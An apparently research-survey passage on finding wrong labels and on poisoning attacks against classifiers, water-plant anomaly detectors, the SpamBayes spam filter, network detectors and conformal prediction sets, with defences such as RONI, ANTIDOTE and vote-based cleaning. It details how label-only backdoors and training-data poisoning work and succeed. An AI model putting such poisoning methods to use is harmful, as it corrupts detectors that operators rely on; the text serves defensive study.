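An operator can look for individual wrong labels instead of correcting for them in bulk. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes most tools for this as giving each label a suspicion score and reporting the labels above a cut-off, so the operator has another threshold to set. To compare the tools fairly, the paper lets each one select as many examples as there are wrong labels in the dataset, so a perfect tool would find them all. This works well for a benchmark, but an operator does not know how many labels are wrong.

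Confident Learning, one of the best-known methods tested, derives its cut-offs from the data. The cut-off for each class is the average probability that a model gives that class across the examples labelled with it. Suppose that texts labelled harmful have an average harm probability of 0.7, and texts labelled safe have an average safe probability of 0.9. A text labelled safe with a harm probability of 0.75 is above the harmful cut-off and counts as a likely error. A text labelled harmful with a safe probability of 0.85 is below the safe cut-off and does not count as one, even though the model rates it as probably safe. The separate cut-offs allow for a model that is more confident about one class than the other. But wrong labels also affect the cut-offs. If many safe texts are labelled harmful, their low harm probabilities pull down the harmful cut-off, and more texts labelled safe count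 as likely errors.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find wrong labels by tracking an image classifier through training. Each image's score rises when the model's prediction matches its label and falls when it doesn't, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the model is. A low total suggests that the label is wrong. To set a cut-off, Li and colleagues move some randomly chosen images into a made-up extra class, so that their labels are certainly wrong. The cut-off is the average score of these images, and the tool reports every image that scores below it.

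Li and colleagues call this rule partly heuristic, and their results show why. If real errors scored like the planted ones, about half of them would score above the average and go undetected. But on a collection of skin images with half of the labels randomly corrupted, the method reached an F1 score of 84%, which requires finding at least 72% of the errors. The real errors must therefore have scored lower than the planted ones. This helped detection here, but it means the planted images did not represent the real errors accurately.

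With only 10% of the labels corrupted, F1 on the same collection was 50%. The drop is partly because there are many more correct labels to report by mistake. A tool that finds 80% of wrong labels and wrongly reports 10% of correct ones has an F1 of 84% when half of the labels are wrong, but 59% when a tenth are. Safety datasets with few errors would have the same problem. Planting errors also uses a larger share of the data when there are few classes. The method moves one image in every K + 1, where K is the number of real classes, which is an eighth of the data for seven types of skin lesion but would be a third for a classifier with only "harmful" and "safe".

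### Clean data for the search

Chibane and colleagues tried to improve tools that detect wrong labels by calibrating the models' probabilities. Uncalibrated models tend to be less confident about rare classes, so the tools flag correct labels in those classes. In a collection of text messages, the five labels ranked most suspicious were all "spam", and three of them were correct. An operator who deleted all five messages would have lost three good examples of the class that mattered most.

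Across 19 datasets, calibration on correctly labelled data significantly improved the classifiers trained after the suspicious examples had been removed. A few dozen calibration examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. When the calibration labels were as noisy as the training labels, the results were not significantly worse than without calibration, and were spread evenly on both sides of the uncalibrated ones. Chibane and colleagues conclude that calibration is beneficial whatever the noise, but their results with noisy labels better support calling it harmless.

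Chibane and colleagues also used clean data to choose the cut-off. They tried removing between 10% and 90% of the examples and kept the percentage that worked best on a correctly labelled validation set. An operator without such a set could still rank the labels by how suspect they looked, but would have to guess how many to remove.

Automatically deleting texts with suspicious labels is especially risky in a benign calibration set. If the tool uses the classifier's own harm probability, the benign texts with the highest scores will rank as the most suspicious, so automatic deletion becomes blind trimming again. The ranking is more useful for deciding which texts a person should review first. The reviewer can then remove the real errors and keep the unusual benign texts, as in Label-Trim.

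### Labels changed on purpose

Wrong labels are harder to find when an attacker has chosen them. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies FLIP, an attack that installs a backdoor in an image classifier by changing only labels. A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, such as a faint pattern laid over the picture. By changing 1,500 of 50,000 labels, or 3%, the attacker made the classifier put 99.7% of the triggered images from one class into another. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points, and the training images contained no alterations to detect.

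One check that Dey and Islam tested compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours, the images that a model represents most similarly. With the simplest cut-off, the check deletes an image if more than half of its neighbours have a different label. This cut-off is fixed in advance, so the operator needs no clean data and no estimate of how many labels were altered.

The check's ability to rank the labels depended on which model supplied the representations. For an attack that relabelled dogs as cats, the AUROC was 0.546, barely better than chance, with a model trained on the altered labels, which had already learned to group the relabelled dogs with the cats. The same check had an AUROC of 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image model that had not been trained on the labels. An operator who audits safety labels with a classifier fitted to those labels risks the same failure, and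 moving the cut-off would not help much when the ranking is so poor.

Other cut-offs depend on facts that the defender lacks. SPECTRE, an established defence, uses the number of altered labels to decide how much data to delete. It also scores each class on a separate scale, so a single cut-off for the whole dataset works badly. When Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 highest-scoring examples overall, they caught only 23.3% of the altered labels, because most of the deletions fell in the wrong classes. Deleting the same number within the affected class caught 80.5%, but a defender who doesn't know which class is affected has to delete from all of them. In another test, against a truck-to-deer attack, SPECTRE nearly eliminated the backdoor but deleted 20% of every class to do so. Since only 3% of the labels were wrong, at least 17 of every 20 deleted images had correct labels.

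A check that compares each image's DINOv2 representation with the average for its class did better in that test. It deleted 6% of the data and left a more accurate model with a weaker backdoor. On three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack survived. This type of check was also the first to fail when Dey and Islam gave the attacker the defender's scoring code, which lets an attacker choose labels that the check won't flag.

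## Clean calibration of a contaminated model: water-treatment anomaly detectors

Bad records in the data used to fit a detector can shift its scores but still leave attacks scoring higher than normal inputs. Recalibrating the threshold corrects for that. Bad records can also damage the ranking, so that no threshold separates attacks from normal inputs. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, ran an experiment that helps distinguish the two cases. They hid attack records in the fitting data of eleven detectors, then reset each threshold using clean, labelled data, so any loss in performance that remained was one that recalibration did not repair.

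### A small water plant under attack

The data come from the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed in Singapore, a small working version of a city plant. The testbed produces about five gallons of filtered water a minute. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, ran it non-stop for eleven days and logged 51 sensors and actuators once a second. They launched 36 attacks during the last four days, although the official dataset page, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, counts 41. In one attack, they switched off a pump and falsified a tank's level reading for twelve minutes to make the tank overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle.

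Ozbek and colleagues used 449,919 of these one-second records, of which 54,621 (12.1%) came from attacks. They dropped seven readings that never changed, which left 44 per record. For ten of the detectors, they split the records at random into 70% for fitting, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They trained these detectors only on the normal records in the fitting part, about 277,000.

### Three kinds of contamination

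Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records to the fitting set as if they were normal. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record. Feature noise instead makes small random changes to some of the normal records. Ozbek and colleagues tried each method at 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the normal fitting set, or roughly 2,800 to 28,000 records, and left the validation and test data unchanged.

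After each contamination, the threshold was chosen to give a high F1 on the validation data. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is the detection rate. Unlike the quantile rule, this method needs labelled attacks and sets no false-positive budget. A detector that flagged every record would have a detection rate of 1, a precision of 0.121 and an F1 of 0.217, so a detector that scores near 0.2 is about as useful as flagging everything.

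| Detector | What the score measures | Clean F1 | Attack records missed, clean | Largest F1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| LOF | Local density compared with that of 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Spread of the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one record | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
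| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest fitting record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Departure from the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Rarity of each reading in a histogram | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts needed to isolate a record | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
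| MCD | Distance from a centre computed without outliers | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

### The loss that recalibration left

Random injection badly degraded several of the best detectors even at 1%, the smallest budget. F1 fell from 0.876 to 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN, from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD and from 0.881 to 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder. Isolation forest, HBOS, PCA and the one-class SVM each lost at most 0.068 in F1 across all twelve combinations of method and budget.

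A badly estimated threshold probably doesn't explain the results for LOF, KNN and ABOD. The validation set held about 67,000 records, including some 8,200 attacks, and came from the same random split as the test set. However, the search evidently did not cover every possible threshold, because at their worst KNN and ABOD had an F1 of about 0.200, slightly below the 0.217 they would have had by flagging every record.

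The LSTM autoencoder needs records in their original order, so Ozbek and colleagues chose its threshold on the first half of the attack period and tested it on the second half, which contains different attacks. Some of its loss could therefore come from a threshold that suited the first half better. They also don't report how each contaminated detector would have done with its old threshold, so the experiment measures the loss that remained after recalibration but can't show how much recalibration helped.

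Similarity-targeted injection was often milder than random injection at low budgets, but became severe for LOF, KNN and ABOD at higher ones. A likely reason is that a random draw includes records from nearly all the attacks, while the 1% closest to the average may come from only a few. At 10%, the targeted method adds almost three quarters of the available attack records, so both methods add many of the same records. Feature noise had little effect, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one strength, 0.15 of each reading's standard deviation.

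### Four readings and two scores

A toy example shows why the detectors differ. Suppose the normal fitting records are the readings 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attack reading of 10 replaces the 4. Each detector then has to score a new normal reading of 5 and a new attack reading of 11.

| Score | Fitting set | New normal reading, 5 | New attack, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest record | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 7 |
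| Distance to nearest record | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance to average | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Distance to average | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 1 | 7 |

With the nearest-record score, the hidden attack makes the new attack score lower than the normal reading, so any threshold low enough to catch the new attack also flags the normal reading. With the average score, both fall by 1.5, but the new attack stays well above the normal reading. The old threshold of 7.5 would now miss the attack, but recalibrating to 4 would catch it again.

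One record in four is heavy contamination. If ten of 1,000 fitting records were attacks at 10 and the rest averaged 2.5, the overall average would rise only to 2.575, and the new attack's distance to its nearest record would still be 1. Sensor readings have physical limits, so a few hidden attacks cannot move the average far. Averages are not safe in general, since one stray logit of 100 ruined a threshold based on the mean.

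KNN in the SWaT study works like the nearest-record score, except that an attack's score drops sharply only once the fitting set contains five records close to it. PCA works more like the average. It finds the patterns in which the 44 readings usually vary together, and scores a record by how much of it those patterns fail to reproduce. All the fitting records contribute to the patterns, so 1% of them have little influence. Isolation forest is protected in a different way. It builds each of its 100 trees from only 256 records, and at the 1% budget two or three of those would be attacks.

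### The same ranking damage without a threshold

Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, measured the effect of contamination with AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. They compared detectors on 47 datasets, first with clean reference data and then with anomalies left in at their natural rate. Average AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.739 for a nearest-neighbour detector and from 0.829 to 0.654 for LOF, but only from 0.796 to 0.764 for isolation forest. The test sets differed between the two conditions, so contamination may not explain all of each drop, but the detectors most affected were the same as in the SWaT study.

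The most extreme case was the http dataset, where the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.016, meaning attacks scored below nearly every normal record. By the paper's figures, the reference data held only about 27 anomalies among 7,000 records. The detector averages the distance to the 20 nearest records, so 27 similar attacks are enough to supply all 20 neighbours. PCA and isolation forest both stayed above 0.99.

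Bershtman and Cohen also tested a partial repair, which they call soft cleaning. It gives less weight to reference records that lie far from their own neighbours, so a new input gains little from being close to one of them. In their own detector, this raised the average AUROC under contamination from 0.769 to 0.797. Using 50 neighbours instead of 5 helped about as much, because a handful of hidden attacks can no longer fill the list of neighbours. Both changes lowered AUROC on clean data by a little under 0.01. Soft cleaning can also make detection worse when hidden anomalies are not isolated, and on one dataset it lowered AUROC by 0.06.

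### Neighbours in time

SWaT's random split makes the collapse look worse than it might be with a new attack. The plant changes slowly and the records are one second apart, so a test record, whether normal or attack, often has a near-copy in the fitting set from a few seconds earlier or later. KNN, LOF and ABOD used a sample of 50,000 fitting records. If that sample kept the 1% proportion of attack records, it contained about 500 of them, or one for every two minutes of attack. Most attack records in the test set would therefore have had similar records from the same attack in the fitting set. An old attack left in a plant's archive would do less to hide a new attack of another kind.

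The overlap may be even greater, because the ten detectors' fitting and test records probably all come from the same four days. Ozbek and colleagues describe their data as pooled from the normal and attack periods, but *DKD-KAN* (2026) gives exactly the same record counts for the attack-period file alone.

Near-copies can also make the clean results look better than they should, because normal test records then get unusually low scores. Bershtman and Cohen found an extreme case in a standard benchmark, which duplicated records in its small datasets before splitting them. In the contaminated setting, an average of 88.5% of test records had an exact copy in the training data. They removed the duplicates because they favour detectors that rely on distance or density.

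One attack also dominates the SWaT scores. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that it lasted 598 minutes, while every other attack took less than 30. It accounts for about two thirds of all attack records. A detector whose only mistake was missing this attack would have an F1 of about 0.51. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues suspect that the performance of two other detectors on SWaT dropped suddenly because they no longer detected this attack. The same could explain much of the collapse here, but Ozbek and colleagues don't break their results down by attack.

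Results from one plant may not carry over to other data. In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) contaminated the fitting data of six neural detectors for network traffic and also chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on labelled data. One detector, DUAD, is designed to discard suspicious fitting records. With 12% contamination, its F1 stayed at about 0.92 on one dataset but fell from 0.675 to 0.437 on another, where attacks looked more like normal traffic. In a separate test, adding 1% of bot traffic to the fitting data made an ordinary autoencoder miss bot attacks completely.

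None of these experiments used records that an attacker had optimised against a particular detector. The small losses of PCA and the other stable detectors therefore do not guarantee that they would resist deliberate poisoning, especially by an attacker who can shape the training data over time. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning distorted PCA detectors.

### What a stable detector costs

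Choosing PCA over LOF lowers the clean F1 from 0.876 to 0.813 and raises the share of attack records the detector misses from 14% to 31%. Isolation forest, the most stable detector, misses 42%. But PCA raises fewer false alarms than LOF. The published F1 and detection rates imply that PCA flags about 0.14% of normal records, compared with 1.5% for LOF, or about two minutes of false alarms a day instead of 21. PCA also took 1.5 seconds to fit, compared with 36.5 for LOF.

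The choice between LOF and PCA depends on how likely contamination is. Random injection of 1% lowered LOF's F1 by 0.478, while PCA's largest loss in any test was 0.045. LOF has the higher expected F1 only if the chance of such contamination is below about one in seven. This estimate assumes the clean scores are accurate, but the random split may have inflated LOF's. An operator who cares far more about missed attacks than false alarms would also weigh the two errors differently from F1.

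Ozbek and colleagues conclude that PCA and the one-class SVM offered the best balance in their setup. But they tuned those two and left most of the other classical detectors at or near their default settings, so they compared particular configurations rather than whole families of detectors. A KNN detector with 50 neighbours instead of five, for example, might have held up better.

### When there is no clean validation set

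The experiment gave every detector thousands of correctly labelled attack records for choosing its threshold. Few real plants have any because, as Wolsing and colleagues point out, staging attacks could disrupt or damage the equipment. Borrowing settings from elsewhere is a poor substitute. For each of four detectors, Wolsing and colleagues took the ten configurations that worked best on one industrial dataset and applied them to two others. On average, these configurations did no better than ones chosen at random.

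When a plant has labelled attacks, they may be more useful for detecting contamination than for resetting the threshold. If a detector's validation F1 falls from 0.85 to 0.34 after a routine refit, the operator should suspect the new fitting data and return to the previous model while someone inspects the data.

A plant without labelled attacks could use the quantile rule instead, but its operators could not tell from the false-alarm rate that the detector had stopped recognising attacks. The calibration records might also come from the same contaminated archive as the fitting set, which could raise the threshold as well.

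## A spam filter that recalibrated on mail written by its attacker

The operators of a water plant can keep an archive from before an attack, but a spam filter learns from recent mail, which anyone can send, including spammers. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) is an early study of a filter that retrains and recalibrates on mail from an attacker. The filter was SpamBayes, which had more than 700,000 downloads at the time.

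### How correctly labelled mail corrupts the filter

SpamBayes learns from messages that users have marked as spam or as ham, the usual term for legitimate mail. It gives each word the score

p = S / (S + H),

where S is the share of spam messages that contain the word and H is the share of ham messages that contain it. A word found only in spam gets 1, and a word found only in ham gets 0. The filter then moves p slightly towards 0.5, so that a word it has seen only once or twice doesn't count as strong evidence.

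The filter scores a new message by taking the word scores furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and combining them into one number between 0 and 1. It files the message as ham if the number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. Users have to check unsure messages themselves, so Nelson and colleagues consider ham filed as unsure nearly as bad as ham filed as spam.

In the study's scenario, an organisation retrained its filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff received. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers. Users marked every attack message as spam, which was correct because the messages were unsolicited, so a search for wrong labels would have found nothing. But each message contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, and the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam.

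Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the attacker adds 101 messages that contain both words in this table.

| Word | Score before the attack | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rare: in 10 ham messages and no spam | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Common: in 2,000 ham messages and 500 spam | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The common word's score barely changes, but the rare word goes from strong evidence of ham to strong evidence of spam. Surnames, product names and technical terms are often this rare, and ordinary business mail contains many of them.

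With 101 attack messages added to 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), reports that the figure was 18% when the attacker used an ordinary English dictionary and 96% in a simulated attack with every possible word. The attacker controlled only about 1% of the messages, but those messages were very long. At 204 messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

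Hidden attacks in a benign calibration set usually raise the threshold and let more attacks through. The attack on the spam filter has the opposite effect. It is meant to cause so many false alarms that users switch the filter off.

### Two new cut-offs from poisoned mail

The attack tends to raise the scores of spam as well as ham. If it added the same amount to every score, the ranking would stay intact, and moving both cut-offs up by that amount would restore every decision. Nelson and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.9 with ones computed from the current mail, a method they call the dynamic threshold defence:

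1. Split the whole training set, including any attack messages, into two halves.
2. Train a filter on one half and use it to score the other.
3. For each possible cut-off t, compute g(t) = (spam below t) / (spam below t + ham above t).
4. Set the lower cut-off where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95.

The two counts in step 3 are the errors that a single cut-off at t would make, so g is the proportion of those errors that are missed spam. Nelson and colleagues also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which give a narrower unsure range.

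With the defence, the filter never filed legitimate mail (ham) as spam at any level of poisoning, and it marked only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail, so users had to sort nearly all the spam by hand. Measuring only the share of ham filed as spam would not have revealed this problem.

Nelson's thesis gives figures that may explain why moving the cut-offs was not enough. In a test with about 1,000 training messages, the Usenet attack at 1% raised the share of spam scoring above 0.9 from 80% to 99%, and the share of ham from zero to 24%. Most spam already scored near the maximum of 1 and had little room to rise, while the scores of ham with many rare words rose a lot. To keep all this ham out of the spam folder, the upper cut-off has to be very close to 1, and most of the spam can then fall below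 it.

The utility function fixes the ratio between the two kinds of error but not their number, so the operator can't use it to cap the number of false positives. It equals 0.95 when 19 spam messages score below the cut-off and one ham message scores above it, and also when the counts are 1,900 and 100. Splitting the data did not remove the poison, because both halves contained attack messages. Some later methods use splits to obtain guarantees against a limited attacker, but this one had no such guarantee.

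### Testing each message before training on it

The other defence in the 2008 paper screens the training data instead of changing the cut-offs. Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, estimates how much each new message would harm the filter. It trains one filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then counts how many of 50 other messages each classifies correctly. It does this for five random draws and rejects the new message if adding it causes a large average drop in correct classifications.

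Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 105 attack messages, made from seven kinds of word list, and on 120 ordinary spam messages. Every attack message caused an average loss of at least 6.8 correctly classified ham messages, and no ordinary spam message caused an average loss of more than 4.4. Any limit between those two numbers removes every attack message and keeps all the ordinary spam. The small training sets make the two groups easier to separate, because one message in 21 has far more influence than one in 10,000.

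The limit is itself a threshold estimated from data, and 120 ordinary messages is a small sample. Even with no false rejections among them, the true rate could be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence. In a larger trial for his thesis, Nelson set the limit three standard deviations below the median effect of 50 calibration messages. RONI again rejected every message of this indiscriminate kind, but also 2.8% of ordinary ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Without any attack, this screening lowered the filter's accuracy on ham from 98% to 95% and raised its accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. Nelson suggests that some of the rejected messages had harmed the filter's accuracy more than they helped it.

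The 50 calibration messages came from the existing training mail, so they could include attacks, which would inflate the standard deviation and loosen the limit. But if ordinary messages have almost no effect on accuracy and all attack messages have the same large effect, seven of the 50 would have to be attacks before the limit let more attacks through.

RONI did much worse against focused attacks, which aim to block one particular future message. In the paper's example, a company wants a customer to miss a competitor's bid, so it sends the customer spam containing words it expects in the bid. The next table gives Nelson's results for attacks that made up 1% of the training mail.

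| Share of the target's words the attacker knew | Targets filed as ham, no defence | Targets filed as ham, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI often misses focused attacks because it measures harm on mail that has already arrived, while the attack targets a future message. The 50 or 100 test messages may never mention the competitor's name or product, so accuracy on them hardly changes. The attack is easier to detect when the attacker knows more of the target's words, because the attack messages then share more words with other mail. RONI rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the words and 25% when the attacker knew them all. A stricter limit would mostly reject more ordinary mail, because many attack messages have no more measurable effect than ordinary ones.

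RONI also takes a lot of computation because it trains several filters for each message it checks. Nelson warns that it could slow learning too. A new kind of spam that resembles legitimate mail may at first lower accuracy on old messages, so RONI might reject the examples the filter most needs.

### A cut-off based on the median

A year after the SpamBayes paper, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied poisoning that hides attacks instead of causing false alarms. The detector in the study looks for sudden surges of traffic in a large computer network, such as when someone tries to overwhelm a server. It learns the usual patterns from one week of traffic and scores new traffic with PCA, as one of the water-plant detectors did.

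The attacker sends extra traffic along one route during the training week, so the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal. Nelson's thesis reports results for Abilene, a US research network. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated attacks. It missed 28% when an attacker who could observe only one link raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, and 38% when the attacker could observe the whole network.

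The original detector's cut-off was derived for errors that follow a bell curve, and it depended on estimates that a few extreme values can distort. ANTIDOTE, the replacement, sets the cut-off at the median score plus a multiple of the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median. The median and the MAD both have a breakdown point of 50%. The multiple comes from the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve. If the scores follow that distribution exactly, 1% of them lie more than about 5.6 MADs above the median.

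The new cut-off alone would not have fixed the old detector. Both cut-off rules gave nearly the same threshold on the original PCA scores. With 20% extra traffic, the old detector's AUROC was close to 0.5, so no threshold could have separated attacks from normal traffic. ANTIDOTE also replaces ordinary PCA with a version that uses the MAD instead of the variance to find patterns, which protected the ranking. The old cut-off rule set the threshold far too low for the new scores, so ANTIDOTE needed both changes. It missed about half as many attacks as the original at any given level of poisoning, and performed only slightly worse on clean data.

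Retraining every week gives the attacker more chances. The detector discards traffic it has flagged before it retrains, but whatever it misses stays in the data it uses to learn what normal traffic looks like. In simulations, an attacker who increased the traffic by 5% a week got half of the later attacks past the original detector after three weeks. The detector had discarded only about 5% of the attacker's extra traffic. Doing the same in a single week required an immediate increase of about 18%, which an operator is more likely to notice.

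ANTIDOTE resisted this slow approach better. When the extra traffic grew by 2% a week, ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20% of attacks after ten weeks, while the original detector missed more than half. At 5% or 15% a week, ANTIDOTE began to discard more of the extra traffic, and the attack weakened after a few weeks. These simulations used artificially stable traffic, because the original detector often performed poorly from one week to the next on the real data even without an attacker. The poisoning methods were designed to attack ordinary PCA, and Nelson leaves open how well ANTIDOTE would withstand one designed to attack it.

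### Stopping the updates

Another option is to limit how far a detector can move before it stops learning. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that flags any input further than a fixed radius from the centroid, the average of its recent data. The detector updates the centroid after every input it accepts, so an attacker can gradually drag the centroid towards a planned attack by sending inputs that lie just inside the radius on that side.

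If the attacker controls all the new data, the centroid keeps moving. But if the attacker supplies only a share ν of the data, ordinary inputs pull the centroid back, and its average shift is at most ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data, the limit is 0.053 radii. An attack one and a half radii from the original centre needs a shift of half a radius, which requires the attacker to supply a third of the data.

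This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every ordinary input. As the centroid moves, some ordinary inputs fall outside the radius, so the detector ignores them and they stop pulling the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α on the false-positive rate. If the rate passes α, the operator restores a safe earlier version of the detector and temporarily turns off updating. The average shift is then at most

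(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

If the attacker controls 5% of the data and the limit on false positives is 1%, this comes to 0.063 radii, only slightly more than before.

The mathematical model assumes the true false-positive rate is known. A real operator has to estimate it from verified benign inputs or from complaints, which takes hundreds of examples when the limit is 1%. An attacker could also trigger the limit to keep the detector from adapting to real changes.

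The stopping rule would suit SpamBayes, where poisoning caused a surge of false positives. It would not help with the network detector, because extra traffic lowered its false-alarm rate along with its detection rate. The operator would need to test the detector on known attacks after each update.

Kloft and Laskov also discuss an earlier result about detectors that never discard old data. The amount of data an attacker needs to move such a detector's centroid grows exponentially with the distance. But the detector also responds more and more slowly to legitimate changes, which are the reason for updating it.

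### Retraining on data that attackers influence

Feedback can distort a threshold even without an attacker. Suppose an operator recalibrates each week to flag 5% of inputs, using only the traffic that the detector accepted the week before. Each recalibration then discards the highest-scoring inputs without checking whether they are attacks, so the threshold keeps falling. The first threshold flags 5% of benign inputs. The second also flags 5% of the remaining 95%, for a total of 9.75%, and the fifth flags 22.6%. Keeping the flagged inputs avoids this problem but leaves detected attacks in the calibration set, so someone has to check at least some of the flagged inputs.

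Many developers use other software to supply the labels. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) models this with a malware classifier that retrains on disguised malicious programs labelled by a second classifier. The first classifier learns to recognise the disguise if the second labels every program correctly, but the programs become the strongest possible poison if they are all labelled benign. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) examines attackers who cause antivirus products to give wrong verdicts, which other developers then use as correct labels. Adding a second automated system is therefore a weak safeguard if the same attacker can fool both. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that companies that train language models on user ratings have a related problem, because outsiders can submit ratings too.

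SpamBayes showed that poisoning can work even when the labels are correct. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) studies a malware classifier that retrains on the new samples that differ most from its earlier data. People can inspect these samples, so the attacker can't add wrong labels and must use correctly labelled samples. To isolate the effect of poisoning, the experiments assume that every added sample comes from the attacker. This is a worst case, but choosing the most unusual samples favours anyone who can produce them on purpose. Even a cut-off based on a batch's median offers no protection if an attacker supplies more than half the batch.

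*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about models that learn from a series of tasks. Most standard defences assume that only a small part of the training data is poisoned, and the paper found none ready to use in this setting.

Poisoned data can also affect a detector beyond the update that first included it. Some detectors keep a store of old examples and reuse them in every update to stay able to detect earlier attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that a single corruption in this store carries forward into all later updates. Kloft and Laskov's safe version has the same weakness if the operator saved it after the poisoning began.

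*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that a defence with a verification step between tasks still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. An attack that poisons 10 of the first 100 tasks and 100 of the first 10,000 could meet that condition, but one that poisons every twentieth update indefinitely does not. A filter that retrains every week on incoming mail gives an attacker the chance to keep poisoning updates at a steady rate like this.

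## Calibration data altered by an attacker: prediction sets with a guarantee

Splitting the training mail did not protect SpamBayes, but splitting works better when an attacker can alter only a few parts and a vote across the parts' outputs decides the result. If enough parts are clean, the attacker provably cannot change the result.

### Votes between time slices

In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues used an early version of this idea in *Casting out Demons* to clean the training data of network intrusion detectors. They assumed that any one attack usually appears in short bursts, so they cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small detector on each. They then ran these detectors on every packet from the next 100 hours, and trained the final detector only on packets that few of the small detectors flagged as abnormal.

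Without cleaning, a detector called Anagram caught none of the attack packets on three servers, because its training data contained the same attacks. After cleaning, it caught all of them, with false-alarm rates between 0.10% and 0.34%. Cretu and colleagues note that a more sensitive threshold would only have added false alarms. The results are somewhat optimistic because they chose the voting rule that gave the best detection. When they planted one attack packet in every slice, detection fell to between 29% and 38%.

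### Sets of labels instead of one answer

Cretu and colleagues did not prove how many poisoned slices the vote could tolerate. Scholten and Günnemann (2024) prove such a limit for prediction sets in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*. For a classifier, a prediction set is a list of possible labels, such as "cat or dog" for a blurred photograph. The classifier scores each label, where a higher score here means a better fit, and the set contains every label whose score reaches a calibrated threshold.

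The quantile rule sets the threshold at the low end of the scores that the calibration images' true labels receive. With 1,000 images and an error rate α of 10%, the threshold is the 100th-lowest score. Coverage, the share of inputs whose set includes the true label, should then average at least 90%.

An alarm threshold is a prediction set with one possible label, "benign". The operator calibrates on benign inputs and flags an input when the set is empty. An attacker can cause a false alarm by removing the label or get an attack through by adding it. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first poisoning attacks aimed specifically at prediction sets.

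### The promise

Scholten and Günnemann assume that the attacker makes at most r_t changes to the training data and r_c changes to the calibration data. Adding, deleting or relabelling a record counts as one change. Altering a record's image counts as two, a deletion and an addition.

A prediction set is coverage reliable if no attack within these limits can remove a label from it, and size reliable if none can add one. A set with both properties is robust. These guarantees apply to the set for a single input, whereas the usual coverage guarantee is an average over inputs.

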